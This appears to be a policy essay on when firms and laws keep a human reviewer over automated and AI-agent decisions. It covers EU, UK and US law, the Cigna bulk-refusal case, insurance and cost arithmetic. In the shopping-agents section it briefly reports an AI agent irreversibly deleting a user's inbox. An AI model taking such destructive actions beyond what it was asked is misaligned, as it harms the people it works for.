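| Law | What the reviewer must do | How this lender fares | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Have real influence and consider all the relevant data | Almost certainly fails | The lender needs one of the three exceptions |
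| AI Act Article 14, from December 2027 | Understand the score, be aware of automation bias, be able to override | May well pass, if she has training and an override button | No minimum time or share of changes applies |
| UK Act | Be meaningfully involved | Probably fails | The lender may automate anyway, but must tell applicants and let them contest the result |
| California's privacy rules | Analyse the score together with other information | Fails | Notice to applicants, and in general a right to opt out or appeal to a person |

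The last row is partly hypothetical because California's privacy law exempts most of the data that lenders handle under a federal financial privacy law.

In Britain the lender could stop employing the reviewer and tell applicants how to object. Applicants would lose very little protection, given what the reviewer does now. In the EU the lender could do the same if it could show that automation was necessary for the loan contract, a condition that the 2018 guidelines interpret narrowly. Otherwise it has to pay for real review. At ten minutes a file, reviewing all 1,000 applications takes 21 people, while reviewing only the 100 refusals takes about two.

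A lender could plant mistakes to check whether those two were doing their job, but none of the laws in the table requires this.

### Three hundred thousand refusals

The best-documented case of token review comes from American health insurance. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company records, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company considered the test or treatment justified. If it wasn't, the system put the claim in a batch for a doctor to sign. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica. ProPublica also reported that one doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in a month.

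At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have occupied more than 70 full-time doctors for the two months. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If so, about 15,000 would have appealed and 285,000 refusals would have stood unchallenged, however many were mistaken. A right of appeal like the one in Article 22 depends on people using it, and a patient billed $50 for a blood test may well decide that an appeal isn't worth her time.

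Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system used simple sorting technology, not AI, to match codes for common, low-cost tests, which helped it pay doctors faster. It also said the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. Both points have some force. Matching a code to a list may need no medical judgement, but then the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the company could have been open about refusing the claims automatically. The patients had already been treated, but they still received the bills.

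Many states, including California, already required a doctor to review medical refusals when Cigna did this, and doctors' names were on Cigna's refusals. The newer California law also bars software from making the decision and requires the doctor to consider the individual patient, but like the earlier laws, it sets no minimum time for the review.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023 and in Connecticut soon afterwards. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims in the California case and let others go ahead. He accepted as plausible the patients' argument that signing refusals in bulk broke their health plans' promise that a medical director would decide what care was necessary. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna had broken the law.

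### Green's objection

Cigna's doctors gave the refusals a legitimacy that software alone would not have given them. Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that legal requirements for human oversight often have this effect. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some ban decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials be free to depart from the machine's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

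Green argues that the policies all assume people can oversee the software, while the experimental evidence suggests that they mostly can't. He also argues that the policies therefore make it easier to adopt bad software. An agency that would face protests over a flawed program can promise that an official will check every result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the program can blame the official.

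A review requirement could do harm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Officials who decide 1,000 cases alone make 30 mistakes, and a program deciding the same cases makes 50. If officials check the program and catch a tenth of its mistakes, 45 remain. If the agency would not have bought the program without the promise of review, the promise has led to 15 more mistakes. The officials would have to catch at least 40% of the program's mistakes for the public to be no worse off.

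Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to argue that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and to show with evidence that the kind of oversight it proposes works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only if the public approved.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) offer a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop*. They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what she can do, but they point out that catching errors is only one of several reasons to have her. She may also give an applicant someone to talk to, take responsibility for the result, or slow the process down. They want lawmakers to state which of these purposes she serves and give her what she needs to do so. On this view, a reviewer who rarely catches mistakes may still be useful to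 an applicant she listens to, but she is of little use to one whose file she opens for eight seconds.

Johann Laux builds on Green in a paper on *institutionalised distrust*. He treats overseers as part of the system that needs checking, and proposes measures such as limited terms, shared decisions and a second layer of people to oversee the overseers. This would cost more than Green's single decision at the start, but it could detect the decline in review quality that sets in after people have approved the same kind of file for a year.

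Green's proposal is also harder to apply to private firms. A welfare office can wait for a public vote because nobody else pays out the benefits, but a bank might lose customers while its rivals' programs were still under discussion. Regulators could avoid this problem by requiring every lender to meet the evidence requirement before using a program, as they do with new medicines. This would also stop lenders from relying on staff who approve decisions without checking them. A lender with a very good program might then have to show only that the program works, and need no reviewer.

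### What regulators have enforced

Cases since 2025 have mostly dealt with explanations. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

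In autumn 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit records and the company did not properly explain why when they asked. A regulator can check quite easily whether a firm answered a customer's question, but it is much harder to find out whether an employee considered a decision before signing off on it. This may be why the authorities have brought so few cases about token review. The Cigna case reached the courts after journalists obtained the company's internal figures, which an ordinary patient would never have seen.

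At €50,000 a year for each reviewer, proper review of the 100 daily refusals costs about €104,000 a year. A €492,000 fine makes that worthwhile only if the lender thinks its chance of being fined is at least 21% a year. Proper review of all 1,000 daily applications would cost more than €1 million a year, so the lender would save money by skipping it even if it were fined €492,000 every year. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

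### Whom these laws bind

These laws set minimum requirements for human review in only a small part of the competition described so far. Article 22 applies to decisions about individuals that affect them significantly, so a firm that uses an AI delegate to buy seals, trade shares or write software can usually give up review without breaking it. The AI Act's high-risk list is wider, since it includes some infrastructure, but the Act excludes military systems.

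Within their scope, the European laws cover foreign rivals fairly well. The GDPR binds a company anywhere in the world if it offers goods or services to people in the EU, and the AI Act binds foreign firms whose systems produce results for use there. A lender that moved its headquarters from Frankfurt to Singapore would therefore still be bound if it kept lending to Germans. Fines are harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, was fined a total of about €90 million by the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities for privacy violations, and has disputed that European law applies to it.

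Firms have more to gain by reorganising how a decision is made. SCHUFA produced credit scores but left the lending decisions to banks, which didn't understand the scores. The CJEU based its ruling partly on the risk that such a division of work could be used to circumvent the law. Uber put a specialist team between its software and its drivers. Neither case proves that the firms designed their arrangements to avoid the law, and lenders used outside scores long before the GDPR. But the legal results depended on these arrangements, which gives other firms a reason to copy them.

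California's law on medical refusals has a different gap. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. Federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules, and in 2024 they covered 63% of American workers with employer health insurance, according to the research organisation KFF. An insurer could therefore have a doctor review one Californian's claim while a program refuses her neighbour's, because the neighbour's employer funds its own plan.

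### Delay and loosening

The EU's postponement came from a programme to make European business more competitive. Rijo traces it to Mario Draghi's September 2024 report on how Europe was falling behind economically. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI delay and separate changes to data law. It estimated that together they could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026 and a vote in the European Parliament on 16 June.

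Competition with other countries is one explanation for the EU's delay, and late technical standards are another. The standards would tell firms how to comply with the AI Act, and the Commission wanted the new dates to depend on when they were ready. Parliament insisted on fixed dates, so the delay can't continue indefinitely without another vote. The same regulation added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. If the EU had simply been giving in to foreign competition, it would have had good reason to postpone the expensive duties but little reason to fix the dates or add the bans.

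The future of Article 22 is still undecided. The Commission's proposal would have turned the right not to face a solely automated decision into a permission for firms to make one if they meet the conditions. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected to this change. The proposal would have kept the same list of conditions but made the contract exception easier to use. For example, a lender could have treated an automated refusal as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

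Member governments resisted the change at first. An early compromise left it out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. A later draft, circulated among the governments by the Council of the EU (2026) in May, kept the wording of a right. But its preamble accepted that a firm may automate a contract decision that a human could also take, and added that the firm should choose the least intrusive of equally effective automated methods. If that idea becomes law, the lender with the eight-second reviewer could probably stop using her and rely on the contract exception, as it already could in Britain.

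The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who said the changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation". The summaries of the position in White's article and in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* cover the definition of personal data, the use of sensitive data to develop AI, and cookies, but don't mention Article 22. White reports that Parliament must settle its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. The current Article 22 applies until they reach a deal.

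Britain loosened its rule in June 2025, and the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's five months later. The timing fits a race between jurisdictions but doesn't prove one, since both governments faced the same complaints from business at home. The EU also had a way to discourage Britain from going further, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection adequate. In December 2025, the Commission renewed that approval for six years despite Britain's looser rule on automated decisions.

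California is the strongest counterexample to the idea that competition between states weakens these laws. It has more leading AI companies than any other American state, and so more business to lose, yet it passed both the law on medical refusals and the ban on firing by AI alone. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas adopted their own limits on automated medical refusals in 2025. An insurer can't avoid a state's law by serving its patients from another state, so a legislature that protects them gives up little business. The California privacy regulator's rule did shrink, but it would have applied to many kinds of companies, including the technology firms the state most wants to keep.

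## Which decisions keep a human reviewer

Outside the loans, dismissals and medical refusals that those laws cover, a firm keeps review only if it has its own reasons to. Five questions about a decision help to predict whether it will:

- Does a rival set the pace?
- Can anyone undo the act?
- Who bears the loss from a mistake?
- Is checking the decision cheaper than making it again?
- Does the decision need a human for people to accept its authority?

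Tomašev and colleagues sort tasks by some of the same features, such as whether the result is reversible and how easy it is to verify. They also want people more involved when success is subjective. They don't list competition, though a firm with faster rivals has to consider it.

### How much each answer matters

In the two-firm example with invented numbers, let a good decision earn €100, while 2% of decisions are bad and cost €1,000 each, and a €5 check catches 80% of those. How much business a lone reviewer can lose to a faster rival before it does better by giving up depends heavily on what a mistake costs:

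| Cost of a bad decision | Business a lone reviewer can lose before giving up |
|---|---|
| €300 | None, because review doesn't pay even without a rival |
| €500 | 3.3% |
| €1,000 | 12.4% |
| €2,000 | 31.8% |
| €5,000 | Any amount, because a firm without review loses money |

If the firm can undo a €1,000 mistake for €300, it has no reason to check beforehand. If outsiders bear half of the €1,000, the firm behaves as if the mistake cost €500.

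The cost of checking matters too. If the firm has no faster rival, a check is worthwhile at up to €16. If reviewing loses the firm a tenth of its business, the limit falls to about €7. Comparing all the suppliers again costs €20, so a buyer who can check an order only that way isn't worth employing in either case.

Authority works differently from the other four. If customers or courts reject decisions that no person made, a firm that drops human review to move faster cannot sell those decisions.

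### Chess after the engines improved

In chess, the value of having a human check the computer's moves changed within about twenty years. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could consult a computer, a month after beating him 4–0 without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who had engines of their own. The amateurs were very good at telling their computers what to examine.

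*Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts Kasparov's view that people at first chose the strategy and left the tactics to the computer. As engines improved, people increasingly did "quality control", making sure that the computer's moves fitted their plans. A buyer who approves a purchasing agent's orders does roughly the same job.

Chess engines then became so strong that players had little left to check. In 2020 the free engine Stockfish began using a neural network to judge positions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) estimates the improvement at about 130 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, enough for the new version to score about 68% against the old one. Players could now treat a recommended move as the best one, so their preparation shifted from questioning the engine's moves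 to understanding them. The paper infers this shift from the timing of the release, without records of who used which engine.

In correspondence chess, players may have weeks or months for each move, and most events let them use engines. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) finds that draws are nearly inevitable between the highest-rated players. A person can still choose the opening, decide which positions the engine should analyse for another night, and steer towards positions that an opponent's engine may misjudge. This fits the argument in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) that where a person adds value can change as machines improve, and that help that was once useful can become harmful.

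A correspondence chess player has plenty of time, so she loses no games by checking her engine's moves, but she can seldom improve them. She remains the player because the title goes to a person. A firm with plenty of time could likewise keep a human buyer to review its AI delegate's purchases, even if the buyer's refusals make its purchasing worse. To find out whether they do, the firm would need to test the delegate alone as well as the buyer and delegate together. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* recommends this comparison for research on human-AI teams.

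### Card payments, transfers and shopping agents

A bank has a second or two to accept or refuse a card payment. If it handles 10 million payments a day, it would need more than 10,000 people to look at each one for 30 seconds, and customers would use another card rather than wait. So software blocks suspicious payments immediately, and the bank asks the customer afterwards whether the payment was genuine. A wrong block is annoying, but the customer can usually pay again within minutes.

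European rules usually require the customer to approve an online card payment, often in an app. A bank may let software decide instead for payments of up to €100 if the bank's fraud rate is no higher than 0.13%, up to €250 at 0.06%, and up to €500 at 0.01%.

A human check on a large transfer costs little compared with the loss it could prevent. Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that in 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to impersonate senior executives of the engineering firm Arup and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer HK$200 million, about $25 million. A person did make that payment, but relied on faces and voices the criminals had faked. In a *call back*, someone rings a number already on file to ask whether the order is genuine. A $10 call is worth making if one in 2.5 million prevents a loss like Arup's.

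American law on business transfers lists callbacks among the security procedures that a bank and its customer can agree on. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent order, so it has a strong reason to answer callbacks carefully. If the customer's AI delegate answers, the callback confirms only that the delegate ordered the payment.

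Laws can also speed up or slow down bank transfers. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer transfers that arrive within ten seconds, and software checks whether the recipient's name matches the account. Since October 2024, Britain has let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer, which leaves time for a call.

Purchases by AI agents are closer to card payments. Under a payment protocol that Google announced in September 2025, a customer who won't be present for a purchase signs in advance a mandate that sets conditions such as a price limit. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's Key Role for AI Agents*, a trade opinion piece, describes restricted digital tokens that let a bank limit what an agent spends.

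Suppose an agent buys the wrong thing once in 50 purchases. For a €12 cable that costs €5 to return, checking the order takes a minute and saves 10 cents on average. For a non-refundable €900 flight, the same check saves €18. A sensible mandate lets the agent buy the cable but requires the customer to approve the flight. Shahidi and colleagues regard learning when to act and when to defer to the principal as a central problem in designing such agents.

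The customer usually bears the loss. Li writes in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that an agent's actions are legally its owner's, and the insurer Chubb warns that a firm may have to answer for harmful outputs because it authorised the system and relied on it. A spending limit caps only losses from spending. Li also describes an agent that irreversibly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, without exceeding any budget.

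### Operations, judgments and mergers

In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had carried out a key stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without a person guiding its movements. It succeeded each time but was slower than a surgeon. An operation on a living patient involves two human decisions, the patient's consent and the surgeon's control of the procedure, and the conditions that keep a human in each one differ.

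Consent must come from the person with the authority to decide. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a doctor must tell a patient about material risks and reasonable alternatives, because the choice belongs to her. But consent authorizes others to act for her, and she doesn't have to approve each act. Someone with an implanted defibrillator agrees to the device once, and it then decides within seconds whether to shock the heart.

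Whether a surgeon keeps supervising a robot depends more on the robot's reliability. Watching a robot operate takes about as long as operating, so supervision is not cheap. If an hour of supervision per operation costs $300 and prevents one death in 10,000 operations, each life saved costs $3 million. If it prevents one death in 100,000, each life saved costs $30 million, more than twice the roughly $13 million the US transport department uses to judge safety rules. Insurers could keep the surgeon in the room for longer than this calculation justifies. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* asks whether malpractice insurance would still pay if software filled in a prescription with no direct human error.

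Courts keep a human in charge almost entirely through the legal authority of judges. A judge faces no rival who might take the case, and the parties bear the consequences of mistakes. To check a draft judgment carefully, she has to read much of what she would need to write it. The law can therefore ensure that a judge signs a ruling more reliably than it can ensure that she reviews it carefully. In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew error-filled rulings. They later explained that a clerk and an intern had used AI, and that the drafts were issued before the usual checks.

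The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that the final decision in court must remain a human activity. In arbitration, where the parties choose a private judge, the rules are easier to change. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on paper, but a human arbitrator must review and approve each award. French law goes further and allows only natural persons to be arbitrators.

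Company mergers take weeks or months, even when rivals are bidding. In Delaware, where many large American companies have their legal home, directors must be human, the board must approve a merger, and the shareholders usually vote on it. In 1985 the state's highest court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The next year Delaware let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for that kind of carelessness, but directors still had to approve mergers.

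People have handed more of the work before the vote to AI. Buyers often take out warranty and indemnity insurance, which pays if the seller's statements about the company turn out to be false. *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance*, by the insurance broker Marsh, reports that these insurers won't support legal checks done purely by AI. But they have accepted a process in which AI read about 10,000 tenancy agreements based on standard forms and people verified 1% of them. Marsh expects lawyers to read the standard forms first and to enlarge the sample if they find mistakes.

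If the AI misread 3% of the agreements, a random sample of 100 would reveal at least one mistake about 95% of the time. If it misread 1%, the sample would reveal none 37% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for detecting common errors but can easily miss a few expensive ones.

### The answers side by side

| Decision | Does a rival set the pace? | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss? | Is checking cheaper than redoing? | Does it need human authority? | What people still decide |
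|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence chess | No | No | The player | Yes, but it rarely helps | Yes, for the title | Openings and what to analyse |
| Card-fraud blocking | Yes, within seconds | Mostly | Bank or shop | Not for a person | No | Whether an unusual payment is genuine |
| Large transfer with a call back | Rarely | Seldom | Usually the payer | Yes, one call | The payer must authorise it | The payment |
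| Surgery | No, though illness may | Rarely | The patient, then the hospital | No | Yes, for consent | Consent and, for now, each step |
| Court judgment | No | On appeal | The parties | Not by much | Yes | The outcome, if the judge reads the draft |
| Merger | Over weeks | Hardly | Shareholders and buyer | Yes, by sampling | Yes | Whether to merge |
| Agent purchase under a mandate | Sometimes | Often | The buyer | Not for small sums | No | Limits and large purchases |
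| Trading | Yes, in microseconds | Rarely | The firm | No | No | Limits |
| Missile defence | Yes, in seconds | No | The ship, or a misidentified aircraft | No time to check | Only to switch it on | When to switch it on or off |
| Nuclear launch | Little to gain from speed | No | Everyone | Yes | Yes, by policy | The launch |
| Code changes | Somewhat | Often, before release | Firm and users | Sometimes | No | Plans and risky changes |

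Human review is most likely to last where mistakes are expensive and permanent, the firm pays for them, and a person can check something the delegate can't. Large transfers meet all three conditions. A customer whose agent buys small items also pays for its mistakes, but she has little reason to want review because the mistakes are cheap and she can often return the goods.

The answers can differ between tasks within one kind of work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, and a plan often takes less effort to judge than a request.

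The need for human authority can keep a reviewer involved even when every other consideration weighs against human review, but it doesn't make the reviewer examine the decision. Courts and company boards therefore need another reason to take review seriously, such as appeals or liability.

### What insurers ask for

Insurers might supply that reason, since they pay for many of the mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 90% of each loss in the two-firm example and charges every firm the same premium. A €5 check then saves the firm only €1.60, so the firm drops it. If the insurer lowers the premium for firms that review by the other €14.40 that the check saves, reviewing saves the firm money again. To do this, the insurer has to know which firms actually review.

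Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that some professional liability underwriters now request evidence of staff training and "human-in-the-loop protocols", and that this evidence will increasingly affect premiums. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* suggests that insurers ask whether a person always reviews important decisions. A questionnaire can show that a firm has a rule requiring human review, but not how carefully its reviewers follow it.

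Much of the insurance market has instead been withdrawing from AI risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 American states by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

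An insurance exclusion for AI gives a firm a reason to be careful, because the firm again bears the whole loss, up to what it can pay. But it doesn't distinguish between careful and careless firms. The insurer W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a firm that reviews every decision gets no more protection than one that reviews none.

Other insurers are already willing to cover AI actions that nobody has approved. Munich Re agrees an error rate with its customer, pays if the AI system does worse, and leaves review to the customer. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, says its new policy insures them "just like any other employee". National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy for small and medium-sized firms from the insurer Cowbell, due in January 2027, that is designed to cover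 losses when an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.

Specialist AI insurance policies are still small. CSIS puts the usual limit at $25 million to $50 million per customer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, argues that insurers could offer limits in the billions by 2030 if they coordinate. The company sells this kind of insurance, so it has a commercial interest in the forecast. The company also warns that agents' capabilities seem to be growing faster than their reliability.

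It is also unclear what the policies would pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but it records what insurers say in public and doesn't predict how they would treat a claim. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only a model that the customer has declared. A firm that changes its delegate's model may therefore lose its coverage.

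Cyber insurers faced a similar choice. CSIS cites a 2025 study in which Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that these insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on improving their customers' security. An AI insurer that requires costly human review could lose customers to one that doesn't, the same problem the purchasing firms face.

### When the first rival drops review

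Human review may last only until the first rival finds a way to drop it, most likely by using better delegates. If no rival is faster, a €5 check that catches 80% of mistakes saves money when the delegate errs 2% of the time and a mistake costs more than about €310. That threshold rises to €6,250 if the delegate errs once in 1,000 decisions, and to €62,500 if it errs once in 10,000. As delegates become more reliable, review therefore disappears from small decisions first. Review of large decisions may also weaken, because people who almost never find a mistake tend to stop looking for one.

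Mistakes can also become easier to undo, for example if banks hold suspicious payments for three days or software makers release changes to a few users first. Firms then have less reason to review, but mistakes also do less harm, so someone who values review only for its results loses nothing. Nobody can make a death on the operating table or a nuclear launch reversible, so the need to catch mistakes beforehand remains in those cases.

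Law and contracts determine who bears the loss, and both can change. Delaware changed its law the year after the Trans Union ruling, and an insurer can change its terms at the next renewal. People also choose how quickly a decision must be made, except in cases such as a missile attack or an illness. For example, a regulator can require transfers to arrive in ten seconds or let a bank hold them for three days.

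Checking can become easier or harder. AI tools can reduce a lawyer's work by finding the ten unusual clauses in a thousand contracts. In chess, though, the machine became so much better than its reviewers that even an easy check was no longer worth much. A person's check stays useful longest when she knows something the delegate can't learn on its own, such as whether she ordered a payment or what she wants her shop to sell.

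The need for human authority is partly fixed. A patient's consent has to come from the patient, and a contest to find the best human player needs human players. The law requires human judges and directors. A government can repeal that requirement, but a single bank or law firm can't get around it just by moving faster. The role of human arbitrators is less secure, because parties who want a cheap, quick result can choose their own forum, and a country that accepts AI arbitrators could attract them.

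Firms can also review less without dropping review entirely. A law firm that spends 15 minutes on each of 10,000 tenancy agreements needs 2,500 hours, while reading a 1% sample takes 25. A firm whose insurer accepts the sample can charge much less, so its competitors have to ask their insurers for the same terms. Marsh says insurers still expect the law firm to stand behind the work, but suggests this may change.
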